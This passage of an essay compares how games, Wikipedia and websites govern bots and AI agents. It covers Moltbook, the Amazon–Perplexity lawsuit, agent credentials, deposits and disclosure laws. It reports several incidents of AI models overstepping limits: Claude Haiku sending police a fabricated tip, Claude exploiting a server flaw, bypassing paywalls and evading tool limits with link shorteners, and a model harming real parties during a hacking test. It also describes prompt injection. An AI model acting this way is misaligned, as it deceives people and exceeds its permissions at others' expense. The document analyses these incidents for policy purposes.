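Whether delegation spoils an activity depends more on the activity than on the platform. A useful test is whether other people are relying on a person to have done it. Ultima Online's players were happy to let vendors mind their shops, and outside games, nobody relies on a person to have ordered the batteries. But a restaurant review is worthless if the reviewer never ate the meal, and a petition loses its force if programs signed it.

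Even harmless errands by agents can hurt people without agents if the goods are scarce. Suppose a clinic posts cancelled appointments on its website at unpredictable times. One patient checks twice a day, while another patient's agent checks every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day. The agent will nearly always find an opening first. Both patients are honest, but the one without an agent is like a player who logs in to mine asteroids and finds them gone.

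An agent acting for a lawful customer can still do harm, but the sceptics are right that a total ban would do more harm in a shop than in a game. A game operator hurts innocent players when its detector makes a mistake, whereas a shop that bans all agents turns away honest customers even if its detector is perfect.

Game operators have also dealt with opponents who can talk. Many gold farms employed people, who could answer a game master's questions, but operators could still trace the gold. These human farms may be a better precedent for today's agents than scripts are, although copying an agent is much cheaper than hiring another worker.

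Games are less useful for understanding attacks on the agents themselves. Players could not persuade a mining script to hand over its ore, but a language-model agent reads what strangers write, and a stranger can hide commands in a post or a product page. Security researchers call this prompt injection. SpaceMolt's pirates used a mild version of it when they sent false distress calls.

### Wikipedia's approved bots

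Wikipedia has had bots since 2002. They correct common misspellings, warn editors about unmatched brackets and do other repetitive work. One of them, Lsjbot, had written a million short articles across several language editions by 2013. On the English edition, a bot's owner normally goes through these steps:

1. The owner creates a separate account that identifies itself as a bot and names the person responsible.
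2. The owner files a public request describing the task, how the program works and how often it will edit.
3. Other editors ask questions, as do members of the Bot Approvals Group, a small body of experienced volunteers.
4. The bot makes a limited number of trial edits, often about 50, and the group inspects them.
5. If the group approves the task, the account receives a "bot flag", which lets other editors filter its work out of their lists of recent changes.

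Approval covers only the task in the request, so a bot approved to fix spelling can't write biographies. The bot's owner is responsible for its mistakes, and any administrator can block it if it malfunctions.

Wikipedia has some advantages over an MMO. Its bots usually have nothing to sell, the site keeps every earlier version of an article, and an editor can undo a bad change in seconds. Wikipedia's bot flag also gives owners a reason to declare their bots, because flagged bots are allowed to edit faster than ordinary accounts.

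Approved bots can still undo each other's work. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, counted how often bots on 13 language editions of Wikipedia reverted one another's edits between 2001 and 2010. A revert restores an earlier version of a page. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while each person reverted other people 3 times on average. Newspapers reported that Wikipedia's bots were at war.

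Geiger and Halfaker re-examined the evidence later that year and rejected this interpretation. They read the comments that bots left with their edits, looked into what each bot was for, and found that the great majority of the supposed fights were routine work. For example, if editors rename an article, a bot may update a page that redirects readers to the old title. If the editors later change the name back, another bot restores the original redirect. That counts as a revert, although both bots did what their owners intended. Bots also edit far more than people do, which raises the raw count of reverts. Measuring conflict between agents from activity records alone can therefore be misleading.

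Wikipedia has been much stricter with language models. In March 2026 the English edition banned using them to write or rewrite articles, except to copy-edit one's own text or translate from another edition. The two policies are consistent. Reviewers can learn a good deal about a spelling script from a few dozen trial edits because it does the same thing every time, but they learn much less about a program that writes something new on each page.

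### Moltbook and the people behind the agents

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. People could read it but were not supposed to post. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness and founding a religion called Crustafarianism, and some observers took this as a sign of emerging machine intelligence.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out how much of it the agents had done by themselves. Most of them ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent every four hours or more to look at the site and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner can tell it to post at any moment. Li measured the irregularity with the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

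*CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap*

These two accounts are invented:

| | Hours between posts | Average gap | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on a timer | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent whose owner often steps in | 1, 1, 1, 13 | 4 | 5.2 | 1.3 |

Li classified accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 percent were human-influenced and the rest were in between. None of the six ideas that made Moltbook famous began with a clearly autonomous account.

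In games, a regular rhythm helps identify bots among people. Li used the same signal in reverse, to find people among bots, but irregularity is weaker evidence because an agent can be irregular for many reasons. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts only a random quarter of those times has a long-run CoV of √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87, which puts it in the ambiguous group. Moltbook also shut down for 44 hours after a security breach. One 44-hour gap among twenty 4-hour gaps gives a CoV of 1.4, so the shutdown could have made a perfectly regular agent look human-influenced, unless Li excluded it.

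Li used the shutdown as a test of the method but gives conflicting explanations of the results. In one passage, Li says people's agents returned first because every owner had to log in again, and reports that 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular. In another, Li says the autonomous agents resumed first because they needed no attention. The percentages in the two passages could both be right, since the second covers three days. The finding that people influenced much of Moltbook is still believable because other evidence supports it, including reporting cited by Li that a flaw in the site let anyone post as any agent.

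Moltbook's headline numbers were also misleading. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 agents per account. A screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows that the homepage later advertised more than 2.8 million agents. Yet the 13.5 million posts and comments that *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) gathered up to mid-June came from only 181,585 agents.

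A few owners could do a great deal of damage. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments in Li's early data, nearly all of them on 5 February. Their comments were more varied than those of other accounts, so a filter for repeated text might have missed them. But when two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which suggests that one script was working through a list. NCSoft likewise found gold farms by looking for characters that moved or traded together.

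Checking that an account was an agent did not work well either. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people got past the check and used the site for mass spam and prompt injection. Moltbook also briefly suspended eudaemon_0, which had posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, for failing a test meant to prove it was an AI. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that 19 percent of the gaps between the account's comments were shorter than a second, so it was almost certainly automated. Game operators make the same kind of mistake when they take a devoted human player for a bot and ban them.

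The distinction between an agent and a person posing as one is also unclear. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 agent owners and surveyed 53. The owners with the most original agents gave them unusual material and changed it when the agents became repetitive. The posts of such an agent are partly the owner's work, even though the owner isn't posing as an agent. For most purposes, a platform would do better to ask who is responsible for an account than whether a human typed the words.

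### Amazon's customers and Perplexity's agent

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, which customers can ask to find and buy things on Amazon while they are logged in. Amazon sued, alleging that the Assistant broke Amazon's terms and did not identify itself as an AI agent. On 9 March 2026 a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case went on.

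Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. One of the appeal judges had trouble applying this and asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Another suggested that the customer might be giving Perplexity a key to Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia.

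The appeals court sided with Perplexity on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out:

1. The customer asks for a product.
2. The Assistant takes pictures of the browser window on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as where to click.
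4. The customer's own browser sends the request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon and that the Assistant, "however advanced", was a tool and not a person (quoted in Ropes & Gray, 2026). The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best price.

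Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The ruling decided only whether to block the Assistant while the lawsuit continues, so Amazon can still argue that the Assistant breaches Amazon's terms of service.

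When the same appeals court decided the Glider case in 2010, it also refused to treat a breach of the operator's rules as a more serious offence, but it held Glider's maker liable for helping bots hide from Warden. The Perplexity ruling was based on a different law, so it doesn't make hiding legally safe for every agent. An agent that connects to a shop from its developer's own servers might also fare worse in court, which gives developers a reason to run agents through the customer's browser. That could also make the agents harder to recognise.

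If the ruling stands, a shop that wants to keep agents out may have to enforce its terms against its own customers. Game operators do this all the time. But CCP could cite empty asteroid belts as evidence of harm when it banned miners, while Amazon would be closing the accounts of people who were trying to buy something. Amazon also sells advertising to influence what shoppers choose, and an agent may ignore it, so Amazon, like a game operator that sells its own currency, has a commercial reason to object to agents that is unrelated to protecting customers.

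### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was testing the model by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, but the page gave no description.

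The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that those instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Wikipedia, by contrast, allows a bot to do only what its approvals group has approved. That rule would be sensible for an automated test on other people's websites, though not for a general assistant.

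Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, in which Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. It attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

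A more serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the challenge in ways that affected real people and organisations. This 21 percent rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the task was to break into systems and the institute tested the model without its usual cyber safeguards.

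Nobody stood to earn money from any of this, so lower prices or an official alternative would not have prevented it. Team Fortress 2's worst bots had no profit motive either, but their owners wanted to upset people, whereas Anthropic wanted to avoid that. It notified the agencies involved, began changing its training, and turned off live internet access for internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. A quick way to reach a principal like this matters more than bans and penalties. If the form had recorded whose agent was filling it in, the police could have called Anthropic in July.

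### Identifying agents and people

An agent identifier is a credential that an agent shows to the websites it visits. In one method, Web Bot Auth, the agent signs each request with a secret cryptographic key, and the website checks the signature with a matching key that the agent's developer has published. An impostor can put a well-known company's name on a request but can't produce its signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a group in 2025 to standardise the method. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, has begun to recognise these signatures, but developers don't have to use them.

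A signature usually identifies an agent's developer, but a website's operator may also need to know whom the agent is acting for. Amazon had the opposite problem. It knew which customer was logged in but complained that the agent did not identify itself. Farmers' behaviour in games suggests that owners will hide their agents if websites block any agent that identifies itself. Wikipedia's bot flag works better because it gives bots privileges. A shop could similarly give signed agents faster access than unsigned ones.

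A personhood credential instead proves that a real person is behind an account. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose that a trusted issuer, such as a government, give each person at most one. The holder could then prove to a website that the credential is valid without revealing their name. The website would see a code that stays the same on every visit but differs from the code other websites see. It could therefore limit each person to one account and make a ban last, but websites could not combine their records of that person.

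Nobody has introduced such a credential across the internet. The closest is World, a private project that scans people's irises, and regulators in several countries have restricted it.

South Korean game operators used to ask new players for their national identity number, and in 2006 large numbers of Koreans discovered that strangers had used theirs to open accounts in Lineage. A cryptographic credential is harder to copy than an identity number, but its holder can still lend or sell it. The credential also does not prove that a person is at the keyboard, because the holder can hand the account to an agent.

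### Limits, fees and deposits

A limit on each account does little if one person can open many:

*what an owner may do = limit per account × number of accounts*

Moltbook owners had an average of 88 agents each, by Wiz's figures, so a limit of ten posts a day per agent would have let the average owner make 880. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) explains that the site asked people to claim their agents in a public post on Twitter, but Li reports that one human account could still control hundreds of agents. A limit per owner would count all of that person's agents together. Lee and colleagues suggest caps or priority queues for scarce things such as appointments, which would help patients who check a clinic's website by hand.

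Ticket sellers already limit how many seats a person may buy, and a 2016 American law, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, forbids getting around those limits. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission sued a Maryland broker, accusing it of using thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to do so. As with gold farms, it is hard to show that the accounts belong together. NCSoft looked at shared logins and payments. Linking accounts this way will be harder when thousands of unrelated customers rent agents from one company, because their requests may all come from the same servers.

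An operator can also make each action use up a resource, as EVE Frontier does with fuel. On the web, Cloudflare began testing a system in 2025 that lets websites charge AI companies for each page their programs read. A fee works only if the website can enforce it, and Claude got around restrictions on paid data. Honest users also have to pay the fee, and the owner of a profitable agent can pay it more easily than a hobbyist can.

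A deposit is gentler because honest users get it back. The farm bot in the opening section made $25 in profit before its ban. If the operator had held a $30 deposit and kept it after the ban, the farmer would have lost $5. If the operator wrongly bans one honest user in a thousand, honest users lose an average of 3 cents each, but the banned user loses $30 and needs a fair appeal. An operator that keeps forfeited deposits also profits from its own mistakes, so it should give the money to someone else, such as the bot's victims.

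A paid game account works like a deposit, because a banned player loses the account and the months spent improving it. Free-to-play games lack this deposit, as do most websites, because their accounts are free.

### Disclosure laws

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

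California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity with the aim of deceiving them to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A clear disclosure makes the bot lawful. The law applies only on websites and apps with at least ten million American visitors a month, and it puts no duty on the platforms.

Neither law fits the false tip in Philadelphia well. California's covers sales and elections. The European rule, even if it applied to an American website, covers direct dealings with people, and it is debatable whether a form that someone may read days later counts.

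Papaya's denials show the problem with relying on people who profit from a deception to disclose it. A disclosure law makes such behaviour easier to punish, but someone still has to discover it. It also matters whether the disclosure identifies individual bots. Fortnite's players knew that some opponents were bots but not which ones, while Wikipedia flags the specific accounts that are bots. On a marketplace, a seller who is haggling needs to know whether that particular buyer is a bot.

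### Admission in stages

An operator can let agents in gradually, giving them more freedom as they prove reliable. Wikipedia does this with trial edits, and Fenris and DeepMind plan to do it in the EVE games. Most commercial websites have no such procedure and either let agents in or try to block them.

A clean trial proves less than it might seem to. A common rule of thumb gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a trial without mistakes:

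*highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trial actions*

A bot that makes 50 perfect edits could therefore still have an error rate of up to 6 percent, or 600 mistakes in 10,000 edits. To be reasonably sure that an agent makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 actions, the operator would need to see about 30,000 actions without a mistake. Wikipedia can manage with a short trial because its mistakes are easy to reverse. A bank or a police force would need a much longer trial, or a person to approve each action.

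The rule also assumes that the agent will face the same situations after the trial, which may not hold if its owner changes its instructions. Wikipedia asks for a new request when a bot takes on a new task. A dishonest owner on a marketplace could also run a well-behaved agent for a month just to earn higher limits, like a gold farm that saves its tricks until EVE Frontier's test cycles are over. An operator can reduce the temptation by raising the limits slowly, holding a deposit larger than the owner could gain by cheating at each stage, and moving the agent back a stage when it causes harm.
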